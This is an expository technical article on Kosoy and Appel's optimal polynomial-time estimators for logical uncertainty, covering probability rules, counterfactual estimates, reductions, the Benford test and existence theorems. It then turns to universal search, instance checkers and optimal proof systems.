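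The same reasoning applies to an event and its opposite. Suppose two people independently write inexploitable estimators P for "yes" and P′ for "no". Exactly one of the two tickets will pay out, so a trader can profit from any gap between P + P′ and 1 by selling both tickets when the sum is above 1 and buying both when it is below. If the number of tickets is proportional to the gap, the trader's average profit is the average of (P + P′ − 1)², so this average must be in F. Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee of this kind for their 2015 algorithm.

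### Conditional probability

There are two natural ways to estimate the probability of an event f given another event L. One is to divide an estimate for "L and f" by an estimate for L. The other is to discard the inputs on which L is false and look for the best estimator for f on the rest, which can then assume that L is true. Ordinary probability theory defines conditional probability as the ratio, so the two methods agree by definition, but for optimal estimators the agreement has to be proved.

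Let χ be 1 on inputs where L is true and 0 elsewhere. Write P_L for an inexploitable estimator of χ, and P_{f|L} for one that estimates f under the promise. Their product should estimate "L and f", and its error splits into two parts:

$$P_L\,P_{f|L}-\chi f=(P_L-\chi)\,P_{f|L}+\chi\,(P_{f|L}-f)$$

A trader who bets against the product is therefore making two bets. One is a bet on L, with the number of tickets multiplied by P_{f|L}, which the trader can compute. The other is a bet on f that counts only when L is true. Neither bet makes more than a vanishing profit, so the product is inexploitable (Theorem 3.2). Rearranging the equation gives the converse, that dividing an estimator for "L and f" by an estimator for L gives an estimator for f that is inexploitable under the promise (Theorem 3.3).

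An estimator for "L and f" can give a higher number than the estimator for L, which would make their ratio, the conditional probability, greater than 1. Kosoy and Appel cap the ratio and show that the cap rarely matters. If the estimate for "L and f" were often higher, a trader could sell tickets on "L and f", buy the cheaper tickets on L, and never lose, because L is true whenever "L and f" is.

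Conditional estimates are less accurate when L is rare, because the bound on a trader's profit is divided by the probability of L. Suppose the bound is 0.00001. If L is true on 10% of inputs, the bound under the promise is 0.0001. At 0.1% of inputs it is 0.01, and at 0.001% it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Multiplication

In ordinary probability theory, every settled mathematical fact has probability 0 or 1, so any two are trivially independent. For a bounded observer, independence should mean that learning one answer gives no usable information about the other. Kosoy and Appel don't define this kind of independence in general, but they prove a multiplication law for one situation where it clearly holds.

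In the simplest case, the input consists of two questions, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently. P₁ and P₂ are inexploitable estimators of the answers f₁ and f₂. Some efficient algorithm can generate random examples of x₁, and another can generate random examples of x₂ together with estimates of f₂ that are right on average. Then P₁P₂ is an inexploitable estimator of f₁f₂. The proof again splits the error:

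$$P_1P_2-f_1f_2=P_1\,(P_2-f_2)+(P_1-f_1)\,f_2$$

The first term on the right is a bet on f₂ with the number of tickets multiplied by P₁, which is an efficient strategy. The second term is a bet on f₁ with the number of tickets multiplied by f₂, which the trader may be unable to compute. But the trader can generate a new x₂ with an estimate of its answer and use that estimate in place of f₂. Since x₂ is independent of x₁, the average profit is the same. This would be an efficient strategy against P₁, so its profit must vanish.

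Theorem 3.4 covers the more general case in which f₁ depends only on part of the input. It requires an efficient algorithm that takes this part and generates random versions of the whole input, together with estimates of f₂.

Two hard-core bits from independent inputs satisfy the conditions, because we can pick a random input, apply the one-way function and compute the bit. The best estimate of the probability that both bits are 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The product rule fails if we use the same bit twice, because the probability that both copies are 1 is 1/2. The conditions don't hold in this case, since we can't generate new examples of the second answer without knowing the first.

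The addition and multiplication rules together give the probability that exactly one of two independent answers is "yes", which is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. If the best estimate for each is 0.9, this is 0.18, so someone who guesses that the number of yeses is even is right 82% of the time. The formula in Yao's XOR lemma gives the same figure for two questions with an error rate of 10%. Kosoy and Appel note the resemblance and suggest investigating it.

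With a polynomial amount of advice, we no longer need an efficient way to generate the answers. The advice can contain a question and its answer, chosen so that the trader does at least as well as it would with a random pair. The multiplication law then holds for any two independently drawn questions of polynomial length.

### How far two good estimators can differ

If optimal estimates are to be *the* probabilities for a bounded observer, two optimal estimators for the same problem should give nearly the same answers. Theorem 5.3 states that if P and Q are both inexploitable, and nearly all inputs have polynomial length, then the average of (P − Q)² is in F. The proof uses the same trade against both estimators, in which the number of tickets is P − Q. It makes almost no profit against either, and the difference between the two profits is

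$$\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(P-Q)]-\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)(P-Q)]=\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]$$

Two estimators P and Q that are merely optimal also agree, for a different reason. Their average is an efficient estimator, and its mean squared error is lower than the average of their two errors by a quarter of E[(P − Q)²]. If P and Q were far apart, their average would have a lower error than at least one of them, so that one would not be optimal.

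If E[(P − Q)²] is at most 0.000001, then P and Q differ by 0.01 or more on at most 1% of inputs. This bound doesn't determine the estimate for any particular input. We could change an optimal estimator's output from 0.3 to 0.9 on one string of each length, and it would still be optimal under the uniform distribution.

### What if a false statement were true?

Suppose N is the product of two large random primes, and the smaller one leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. What remainder would the larger one leave if the smaller one left remainder 1 instead? In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything, so every answer is vacuously correct. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

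Still, one answer seems better than the others. If the smaller prime leaves remainder 1, the larger prime must leave the same remainder as N. An estimator that relies on the promise can therefore read the answer off N. We can also run it on an N for which the promise is false. For N = 21 = 3 × 7, it would answer that the larger prime leaves remainder 1, because 21 does. (In reality, 7 leaves remainder 3.)

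Uniqueness alone doesn't justify this answer, because it makes conditional estimators agree only on inputs where the condition L is true. Elsewhere they could output anything. But if an efficient algorithm can't tell where the condition is false, it can't behave differently there either. To make this precise, let R be an inexploitable estimator of the probability that L is true, and let P and Q be two conditional estimators. Betting against R with (P − Q)² tickets makes almost no profit, so

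$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,(P-Q)^2\right]\approx\Pr[L]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[(P-Q)^2\mid L\right]$$

By uniqueness, the right-hand side is small. If R is never less than c times Pr[L], the left-hand side is at least c·Pr[L]·E[(P − Q)²]. The average difference over *all* inputs is therefore small too, although the bound is 1/c times as large as the one under the promise (Theorem 5.4). An earlier forum post, *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, gives a similar condition.

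In the example with primes, suppose one half is the best estimate of the probability that the smaller prime leaves remainder 1. Then R and Pr[L] are both one half, and c is 1. Every inexploitable conditional estimator must give nearly the same answers as the method of reading off N, including on numbers for which the condition is false. This guarantees nothing for 21, because 21 is easy to factor.

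The condition that R stays above a fixed level is essential. The theory gives no determinate answer to "What if 7614829 were even?", because the last digit shows that the number is odd. Here R estimates the probability that a number is even, so it would be close to 0 on odd numbers, and two conditional estimators could disagree there without giving a trader any opportunity to profit.

Kosoy and Appel mention a possible use in decision theory, where other researchers had suggested that counterfactual questions like these could help resolve paradoxes. A deterministic program that chooses between two actions can take only one of them, so asking what would happen if it took the other is contradictory. Theorem 5.4 can still give a definite answer as long as no efficient estimator can rule out the other action. This guarantee no longer holds once the program can predict its own choice. Even a definite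 answer might not be the right one for making decisions, since it only extrapolates from cases where the condition is true.

### Carrying an estimator from one problem to another

A reduction π turns each question x of one problem into a question π(x) of another with the same answer. If P is an optimal estimator for the target problem, we want P(π(x)) to be optimal for the original problem. Kosoy and Appel show with a simple example that the reductions used in average-case complexity don't guarantee this. Those reductions are designed for algorithms that are nearly always right.

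The original problem is to find the inner product of x and r modulo 2, given two random strings x and r. This is easy, so the best possible error is 0. The reduction applies a one-to-one one-way function g to x and leaves r alone:

$$(x,r)\;\mapsto\;(g(x),r)$$

The reduction preserves every answer and maps the original distribution exactly onto the target distribution, which is more than average-case complexity requires. But the target problem is to guess Goldreich and Levin's hard-core bit, for which the constant estimator 1/2 is optimal. Using that estimator for the original problem gives a mean squared error of 1/4.

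The reduction fails because it makes the problem harder. To show that P(π(x)) is optimal, we have to turn any better estimator for the original problem into a better estimator for the target problem. An estimator for the original problem takes x as input, but in the target problem we have only π(x). Kosoy and Appel therefore require the reduction to be *pseudo-invertible*. Given y, an efficient algorithm must be able to sample an x that π maps to y, with approximately the right probabilities. We can then run the better estimator on this x, which need not be the one we started with. For example, if π deletes an irrelevant random label, we can add a new one. In the failed example, recovering x would mean inverting the one-way function.

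Pseudo-invertible reductions also need more than Levin's domination condition, which only requires that no question become more common by more than a polynomial factor. An efficient algorithm must be able to approximate the distribution of π(x) by reweighting the questions in the target distribution, with all weights below some constant.

Some reductions use coin flips and preserve the answer only on average. We can handle these by running the reduction many times and averaging the estimates. The sampling error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of runs, so 10,000 runs leave an error of about 0.01. Because a polynomial number of runs can't make this error negligible, the theorems require a class F that permits larger shortfalls.

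Complete problems still exist under these stricter reductions. Kosoy and Appel construct one for NP questions with samplable distributions. Each of its inputs contains a program that checks certificates, a time limit, a program that generates questions, and a question x produced by running the generator. To reduce another problem to it, we put that problem's two programs in front of x and add random bits to make them the right length. We can easily undo this by reading x off the result. The weights needed are constant but can be huge. If the two programs are 100 and 200 bits long, a random input begins with both with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the weight is 2³⁰⁰. The guarantee is useful only for inputs large enough to make the shortfall much smaller than 2⁻³⁰⁰.

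### Kosoy's version of the Benford test

The Benford test asks for probabilities that approach p on sentences whose truth values look like flips of a coin with bias p. A comment under a post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series suggested that calibration would be enough to pass a version of it. Suppose the bias is 0.301, and an optimal estimator outputs between 0.4 and 0.5 on some share of the questions. Calibration requires the correct answer to be "yes" for at least about 40% of those questions. But an efficient algorithm can pick out the same questions by running the estimator, so if the answers look like flips of the biased coin, only about 30.1% of them can be "yes". Both conditions can hold only if the share of such questions shrinks to zero.

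Kosoy (2015), in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, worked this out for the forerunners of the two-parameter estimators. A problem is *irreducible with expectation p* if, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-p)\,A(x)\right]\right|$$

is in the class of permitted errors. A selects questions, and the condition prevents it from finding a sizeable set on which the average answer differs much from p. The algorithms can use polynomially many random bits and a logarithmic amount of advice.

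Kosoy's main theorem is that a problem is irreducible with expectation p exactly when the constant p is an optimal predictor. (The program has to round p, which may be irrational, like log₁₀ 2.) If the constant is optimal, no trader can profit from it. Selecting questions is a simple kind of trading, so the problem is irreducible. For the converse, we have to show that traders who buy different numbers of tickets on different questions can't profit either. Such a trader is equivalent to an average of selectors, each of which picks the questions on which the trader buys more than some threshold number of tickets. If every selector's profit is small, so is the trader's. By uniqueness, every optimal predictor for an irreducible problem is then close to p on average.

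To connect this with Garrabrant's irreducible patterns, Kosoy makes three changes to Garrabrant's definition:

- The answers can come from any function with values between 0 and 1, and need not record whether sentences are provable.
- The selecting programs can run for any polynomial in a basic time limit t, with a separate constant in the bound for each polynomial. Garrabrant uses one time limit and one constant.
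- The selecting programs can flip coins.

The bound on the deviation keeps its double logarithm and its factor for program length. Kosoy proves that any pattern meeting the modified definition is also irreducible in the new sense, for uniformly random strings of each length. This holds because there are 2^k strings of k bits, so any sizeable selection contains an enormous number of them, and the bound forces the selection's average very close to p. To conclude that optimal predictors approach p, Kosoy also needs t to grow faster than 2^((log k)^m) for every fixed m, which is well beyond polynomial time.

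This doesn't directly cover the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3, which make up a vanishing share of all strings. We could instead draw n at random from the ℓ-digit numbers and ask whether 3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1. If no efficient algorithm can pick out values of n for which the share of leading 1s differs noticeably from log₁₀ 2 (about 30.1%), an optimal predictor's answers will be close to log₁₀ 2 for most n. There must be many values of n at each size, because a single bit of advice could store the answer if there were only one.

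The conclusion is also weaker than Garrabrant's in one respect. A program that passes the original test can output probabilities far from log₁₀ 2 for only finitely many n, while an optimal predictor can output an absurd probability for one ℓ-digit n at every length ℓ.

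## When does an optimal estimator exist?

The rules for adding and multiplying optimal estimates are useful only for problems that have optimal estimators. Proving that a particular estimator is optimal means proving that no efficient algorithm does better, and such proofs are rare. Even the proof that one half is an optimal estimate for a hard-core bit depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Kosoy and Appel avoid this difficulty by proving two theorems that guarantee an optimal estimator exists without specifying its estimates.

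Both theorems are about estimators with a computing budget j as well as an input size k. Without a budget, there may be no best estimator. Suppose k^c steps are enough to settle all but a fraction 1/c of the questions, and the rest look like coin flips. An estimator that takes k² steps has a mean squared error of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and one that takes k³ steps has an error of 1/12. Every polynomial-time estimator then has a larger error than some slower polynomial-time estimator, and the difference doesn't shrink as k grows.

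### Putting the best program in the advice

Every distributional problem has an optimal polynomial-time estimator if the algorithms can use a logarithmic amount of advice (Theorem 5.1). For each k and j, the advice is the program with the lowest mean squared error on the questions of size k, among all programs of up to about log j bits run for j steps. The estimator runs that program. The forum post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* contains an early version of this result.

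A rival may still do better than the estimator at the same budget. If the rival takes j² steps when its budget is j, it may beat the best program that stops after j steps. But when the estimator's budget is, for example, j³ and j is large, the rival is one of the programs the estimator could have been given, so the estimator does at least as well. In general, the estimator does at least as well as each rival once it has a polynomially larger budget.

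The theorem is of limited practical use because choosing the best program requires correct answers to check the estimates against. For some problems, no algorithm can compute the advice. For others, computing it might take exponential time, and Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of the result as a fast algorithm that relies on slow preparation. The theorem also guarantees that an optimal estimator exists without specifying its estimates. For example, there is an optimal estimator for whether a remote digit of pi is 7, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it always outputs one tenth.

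### Learning the best program from solved examples

Theorem 5.2 removes the need for this advice when the problem is *samplable*, meaning that an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam in which the examiner also has limited computing power but knows the answers to questions that the candidates can't easily solve. For example, an examiner can pick two large random primes, note whether the smaller one leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and ask candidates for that remainder given only the product of the primes.

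Let l be log₂(j + 2), rounded down. For yes-or-no questions with exact sample answers, the estimator works as follows:

1. Generate 2l² random questions with their answers.
2. Run every program of at most l bits on each question for j steps, and treat the outputs as estimates.
3. Calculate each program's mean squared error on these examples.
4. Run the program with the lowest error on the question we want to answer.

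In statistics, choosing the hypothesis with the lowest error on a sample is called *empirical risk minimisation*. With a budget of j = 1,000,000, l is 19, so there are 1,048,575 programs to try on 722 examples. This takes about 757 million runs of up to a million steps each. The amount of work is still polynomial in j, because there are only about 2j programs with at most log j bits. If the programs could have j bits, there would be about 2^j of them.

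(The number of examples differs within the paper. The introduction gives l⁴, which an earlier version of the proof used, while the current proof uses 2⌈B²⌉l² for answers between −B and B. This is slightly too few for the proof's own probability bound, because a squared error can be as large as 4B². Using 8⌈B⁴⌉l² examples fixes the problem.)

A sample of 722 examples is enough to compare a million programs. The chance that a given program's measured error is off by more than 1/√l falls exponentially with l, faster than the number of programs grows. So all the measurements are probably within 1/√l of the truth, in which case the chosen program's true error is at most 2/√l above the lowest.

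This is a case of *agnostic PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*. "Agnostic" means that none of the hypotheses has to be right, and the goal is only to do nearly as well as the best of them. Getting within about ε of the best of H hypotheses takes roughly (log H)/ε² examples. Since log H is about l and ε is 1/√l, the learner needs roughly l² examples.

The guarantee is weak at realistic budgets. For l = 19, the margin 2/√l is about 0.46, while always answering one half has an error of only 0.25. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require l = 40,000 and a budget of about 2^40,000. The theorem uses so few examples because it also covers estimators limited to very few random bits. With a polynomial number of random bits, we can use a million examples at j = 1,000,000, and the chosen program will almost certainly be within 0.008 of the best one. But the search still can't include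 a 1,000-bit program until the budget is close to 2^1,000.

The sample answers can also be noisy. Suppose each question is a circuit, and we want to know the share of inputs on which it outputs 1. Running the circuit on one random input gives 0 or 1, which is right on average. If p is a program's estimate, f the correct answer and t the noisy one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-t)^2]\approx\mathbb{E}[(p-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-t)^2]$$

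The last term is the same for every program, so on average the noise doesn't change which program looks best.

The estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses, so a uniform sampler gives a uniform estimator. It is still optimal compared with estimators that use a logarithmic amount of advice, because the code and advice of any such estimator together form one short program, which the search will eventually include.

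We can therefore write down an optimal estimator for the question about the smaller prime without knowing whether factoring is easy. If some program factors quickly, the search will find it once the budget is large enough. If no efficient program beats a coin flip, the estimates will be close to one half on average. Kosoy and Appel describe the method as a variation of Levin's universal search, which also tries all short programs.

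### Questions that come without answers

Kosoy and Appel very roughly compare samplable problems to NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. If the sampler always gives correct answers, the random bits that produced a question certify its answer, because anyone can rerun the sampler on them.

Remote digits of pi are not known to be samplable, because although it's easy to pick a random 100-digit position, nobody knows an efficient way to generate such positions together with their digits. Random 3-SAT has the same difficulty. We could choose an assignment of true and false first and then write only conditions that it satisfies, but every puzzle made this way has a solution, and the distribution of puzzles differs from the original. For problems like these, Theorem 5.1 still gives an optimal estimator, but only with advice that may be very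 hard to find.

### What the special error class allows

Both theorems use the class in which the shortfalls, weighted by 1/(j log j), add up to at most M log log p(k) for some constant M and polynomial p. This class is needed because the estimator may be slow to match the accuracy of competing estimators.

Suppose the answers look like coin flips to any method that takes fewer than a million steps, and a million steps is enough to compute them. A rival that takes j² steps at budget j gets the answers at budget 1,000, while the estimator doesn't get them until budget 1,000,000. Between those budgets, the estimator's shortfall is 0.25. The weights are spread about evenly over log log j, which increases by 1 each time the budget is squared (with logarithms to base 2). The delay therefore adds about the same amount to the weighted shortfall whether the solution takes a million steps or 10^100.

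A rival that takes j^c steps can be ahead for a distance of log c. Its running time can also depend on k. At small budgets, a running time such as k·j is j raised to a power of about log k, so the distance can reach log log k, which explains the limit in the definition. Kosoy (2015) used log log weights earlier, in a forum post about a forerunner of this class.

The disadvantage is that the class also ignores some delays that matter. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the budgets too small to solve it cover a distance of about log log T. If log log T is at most a constant multiple of log log k, an estimator can give arbitrary answers at all of these budgets and still count as perfect.

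| Time needed, T | log log T for k = 2^20 | log log T for k = 2^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| k³ | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| k^(log k) | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| 2^(√k) | 10 | 500 |
| 2^k | 20 | 1,000 |

For comparison, log log k is 4.3 in the first case and 10.0 in the second. The value for k^(log k) is always twice log log k, so it stays within the limit, while the values for 2^(√k) and 2^k eventually exceed any constant multiple of log log k. A time such as k^(log k) is *quasi-polynomial*, which means at most 2 raised to a fixed power of log k. Kosoy and Appel prove that any problem solvable in quasi-polynomial time counts as fully known under this class. For k = 2^20, or about a million, k^(log k) is 2^400 steps, far more than any computer can run.

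By the same arithmetic, an estimator could give meaningless answers at the budgets j = k, j = k² and even j = k^100 for every k and still meet the definition. The estimators in the two theorems do better, because each matches any given polynomial-time estimator at some larger polynomial budget, apart from the sampling error in Theorem 5.2.

### When one bit of advice makes the difference

Some problems have no uniform optimal estimator. Suppose the only question of each size k is whether program number k in some list eventually halts. Two very simple rivals are an estimator that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no". At every size, one of them has an error of 0.

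A uniform optimal estimator's error could exceed the first rival's by at most some vanishing ε₁(k), and the second's by at most some vanishing ε₂(k). Its error at every size would then be at most ε₁(k) + ε₂(k), which also vanishes. By rounding its estimates, we could tell whether each program halts, with finitely many exceptions that we could store in a table. No algorithm can do this, so no such estimator exists. With one bit of advice, the problem is trivial, because the bit can be the answer.

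Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal uniform estimator is also optimal compared with estimators that use a constant number of advice bits. Those bits have only finitely many possible values, and fixing any one value gives a uniform estimator that the optimal one already has to match. If the answer is "yes" or "no" and depends only on the input's size, one advice bit can store it, so an optimal uniform estimator would have to be essentially perfect.

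Under the special error class, the estimator can be wrong at many budgets, so the conclusion is weaker. Kosoy and Appel turn a uniform optimal estimator into an algorithm that picks a random budget j up to 2^((log p(k))^m), with probability proportional to 1/(j log j), and rounds the estimate at that budget. The estimator's weighted errors add up to at most M log log p(k), while the weights add up to about m log log p(k). If m is large enough compared with M, the algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time. A problem therefore has a uniform optimal estimator only if a randomised algorithm can solve it in quasi-polynomial time.

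### Sequences with one sentence per size

This rules out the most obvious way to apply optimal estimators to the Benford sentences, which is to make "3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1" the only question of size n. When the sentence is true, the estimate log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 has a squared error of about 0.49, while an estimator that always assigns probability 1 has an error of 0. If infinitely many of the sentences are true, the constant estimate log₁₀ 2 isn't optimal. An optimal estimator would have to get essentially every sentence right, even if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the first digits from random ones.

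This problem arises because the definition requires a separate comparison at each size. If 30.1% of the sentences are true, always answering 1 has an average error of about 0.70 over many sizes, compared with 0.21 for the constant estimate. The Benford test avoids the problem because an irreducible pattern is defined by frequencies over many sentences. Optimal estimators also avoid it if n is drawn at random from all the ℓ-digit numbers.

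The forum post *optimal predictors for global probability measures* instead uses a single distribution over all inputs and predictors that have only a budget j. We could give the nth Benford sentence a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), and always answering 1 would no longer be the best strategy. But predictors can use about log j bits of advice, which is enough to store the first log j answers. The later sentences have a total probability of only about 1/log j. If the permitted shortfall can be that large, a predictor's answers to those sentences don't affect whether it counts as optimal. Kosoy and Appel's special class permits a shortfall of 1/log j, so under that class we would need a distribution that gives later sentences more weight.

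### Is constant advice enough for NP?

Kosoy and Appel's complete problem for SampNP, the class of NP problems with samplable distributions, has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice (Theorem 5.1). With no advice, it has none if NP contains a problem whose answer depends only on the input's size and that no randomised algorithm can solve in quasi-polynomial time. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether a constant number of advice bits is enough.

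An optimal estimator exists if the complete problem has a perfect estimator without advice, which would be a version of Impagliazzo's Heuristica. If it has none, Kosoy and Appel say an optimal estimator may or may not exist, and this distinction could divide Impagliazzo's worlds further. They add that the advice complicates the comparison and that the question probably has a natural version without it.

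There is a reason to expect the answer to be no, which they don't discuss. Suppose that for each size k there is a list of NP questions, and we draw the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on. Suppose also that no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the answers from independent coin flips. An estimator with three bits of advice can store the first three answers and assign probability 1/2 to the rest, which gives an expected squared error of 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. With four bits the error is 1/64. For any constant number of bits, an estimator with more bits can achieve a lower error, by a margin that doesn't shrink as k grows.

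The complete problem includes any such list with a fixed probability, so it would have no optimal estimator with constant advice either. This argument assumes that NP contains questions of this kind, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer to the original question.

Kosoy and Appel also mention existence results, which they left out of the paper, for questions whose answers depend on the estimators themselves. Such questions come up when bounded players in a game try to predict one another. The proofs use a fixed-point theorem and need random advice strings.

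Kosoy's more recent work includes algorithms that handle much narrower classes of patterns without searching through all short programs. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms that predict a sequence one symbol at a time, with limits on the number of mistakes. One limit depends on the size of the smallest *straight-line program* for the sequence, which is a list of rules that each join two earlier pieces. For example, 11 rules are enough to write "01" 1,024 times, because one rule joins 0 and 1 and each of the other ten doubles the result. Another limit depends on how many states an automaton needs to compute any symbol from the digits of that symbol's position. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) studies automata that read these digits from right to left, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a trade-off between the efficiency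 of the predictors and the range of patterns they cover.

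## Can one algorithm or proof system be the best for a problem?

Kosoy and Appel's estimator tries all short programs and keeps the one that does best on solved examples. Levin's *universal search*, from 1973, also tries all programs, but it needs no solved examples because it works on problems whose answers are easy to check.

Suppose we have two programs for finding a factor of a number, and we don't know which is faster on the number in front of us. The simple solution in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, is to run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program alone. Universal search does the same with every possible program:

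1. Give each program a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, where l is its length in bits.
2. Whenever a program stops, check its output. For a factor, this means doing one division.
3. Stop at the first output that passes the check.

If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the shares add up to at most 1. An l-bit program that needs t steps, including the check, then finishes after at most

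$$2^{l}\cdot t$$

steps of the whole search. The factor 2^l is the same for every number we might want to factor, so universal search is as fast as any program up to a constant.

For a 100-bit program, the constant is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If the program takes a million steps, the search could take 40 billion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, it restarts every program shorter than i bits and runs it for 2^(i−l) steps. All the phases together take less than 4 × 2^l × t steps, not counting the overhead of simulating the programs.

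The search in effect ranks programs by their length plus the logarithm of their running time. A 60-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps scores 100, while a 100-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps scores 120. The search therefore reaches the shorter program's answer about a million times sooner, even though that program takes about a million times as many steps.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) stresses that this kind of optimality ignores constant factors, and suggests that people must have a built-in way of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. Levin also asks whether any complete search problem has an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on an infinite subset of the inputs.

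### Why the answers must be checkable

Universal search fails on plain yes-or-no questions. A short program that always answers "no" stops almost immediately, and the search has no way to check whether a bare "no" is right.

We can get part of the way to a best algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true, because a satisfying assignment is easy to check. In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum present Yuri Gurevich's result that universal search finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time if and only if P = NP. So if P = NP, we could already write a program that is fast on satisfiable formulas, even without a proof that it is fast. But the search never stops on an unsatisfiable formula, so to answer "no" we would have to know how long to wait.

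Even on satisfiable formulas, finding an assignment can take much longer than recognising that one exists. Consider a formula that expresses "a × b = 7614829, where a and b are both greater than 1". A program that recognises satisfiable formulas of this form can run a fast primality test and answer "yes" if the test shows that the number is composite. Universal search has to find the factors, which could take far longer for a large number. Chen and Flum prove that universal search is not the best way to recognise satisfiable formulas if some problem in NP ∩ coNP has no polynomial-time algorithm. However, its running time on a satisfiable formula is within a polynomial of any other algorithm's worst-case time over all satisfiable formulas of the same length or shorter, because any algorithm that recognises satisfiable formulas can be used to find an assignment by fixing one variable at a time.

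Marcus Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* uses proofs instead of checks. It looks for formal proofs that a program is correct and for bounds on its running time, then spends most of its time on one fast program. This avoids the factor 2^l but adds an even larger fixed delay. Its speed guarantee also covers only programs that its axioms can prove correct. Chen and Flum study a similar search and show that, for any decidable problem outside P, the axioms can prove the search correct only if they can prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for consistent axioms of this kind.

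### Checking a program by questioning it

We can check some yes-or-no answers by asking the program further questions. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave an example with networks. Suppose a program answers that two networks, G and H, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. We flip a coin to choose G or H, shuffle the labels of the chosen network, and ask the program whether the result matches G. If the networks are different, a correct program answers "yes" when we chose G and "no" when we chose H. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about our choice, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds of this test is about one in a million.

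An *instance checker* is an efficient randomised procedure that queries a program in this way about an input x. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs the correct answer for x. If the program is faulty, the checker may output "?", but it outputs a wrong answer with only exponentially small probability.

Boaz Barak used instance checkers to extend universal search. Fortnow and Santhanam describe the algorithm in *Hierarchy Theorems for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*. At stage m, it runs the checker on an input x with each of the first f(n) programs in a list, where n is the length of x and f grows polynomially. Each time the checker makes a query, the algorithm runs the program for m steps to get an answer. The algorithm stops when the checker outputs "yes" or "no".

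If some correct program takes t steps, the algorithm almost certainly stops by stage t, after at most t² steps times a polynomial in n. The checker may run the program on other inputs, so t has to be long enough for the program's slowest inputs. The algorithm therefore isn't necessarily close to the best on every input.

Every complete problem for exponential time or polynomial memory has an instance checker, so we can write down an algorithm for it whose worst-case running time is within a polynomial of the best possible. Barak used this algorithm to prove that randomised algorithms can solve more problems when given more time. Nobody knows how to calculate the algorithm's running time efficiently, so Barak's proof supplied an approximation of it as advice. Fortnow and Santhanam reduced the advice to one bit.

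### Optimal proof systems

We can also make a "yes" checkable by requiring a proof. The standard example is *tautologies*, formulas that are true under every assignment of truth values to their variables, such as "p or not p". We could prove that a formula is a tautology by checking every assignment, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a *proof system* for a set of statements as a polynomial-time function f that maps strings onto the set. If f(w) = φ, then w is a proof of φ. Every statement in the set therefore has a proof, and no other statement does.

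One proof system *simulates* another if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than the other's. An *optimal* system simulates every other system for the same set. A *p-optimal* system meets the stronger requirement that, for each other system, some polynomial-time algorithm translates that system's proofs into proofs in the p-optimal system.

Cook and Reckhow showed that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. To prove NP ≠ coNP, we would therefore have to show that every proof system needs superpolynomial-length proofs for some tautologies. If we had an optimal system, we would only have to show this for that system.

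To build an optimal proof system by accepting proofs from every possible system, much as universal search runs every program, we would have to exclude functions that sometimes output non-tautologies. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this.

### From proofs to algorithms and back

Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, proved that tautologies have a p-optimal proof system exactly when they have an *optimal algorithm*. This is an algorithm A that decides which formulas are tautologies and, for every other such algorithm B, satisfies

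$$\text{time}_A(\varphi)\;\le\;p\left(|\varphi|+\text{time}_B(\varphi)\right)\quad\text{for every tautology }\varphi$$

for some polynomial p. The condition says nothing about how long A takes on formulas that aren't tautologies.

We can turn a p-optimal proof system P into an algorithm by using universal search to look for a P-proof of φ. Any other algorithm B also defines a proof system, in which a proof of φ is a complete record of B's computation accepting φ. Since P is p-optimal, an efficient translator turns these records into P-proofs. The universal search includes a program that runs B and then translates the record, so the search takes at most polynomially longer than B on each tautology. We run the search alongside a slow method that checks every assignment, so that the combined algorithm always stops.

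**From an algorithm to a proof system.** Let A be an optimal algorithm and g any proof system. For each n, we can write a propositional formula S_n that says "g outputs only tautologies on strings of length n". All these formulas are true, and they are easy to recognise from their form. Another algorithm could therefore accept them immediately, so A, being optimal, must accept them in polynomial time. We can then build a new system in which a proof consists of g's program, a g-proof w and some padding. The new system runs A on S_n, where n is the length of w, for as many steps as the padding allows. If A accepts, the system outputs g(w). This output is always a tautology, because A accepts S_n only if S_n is true.

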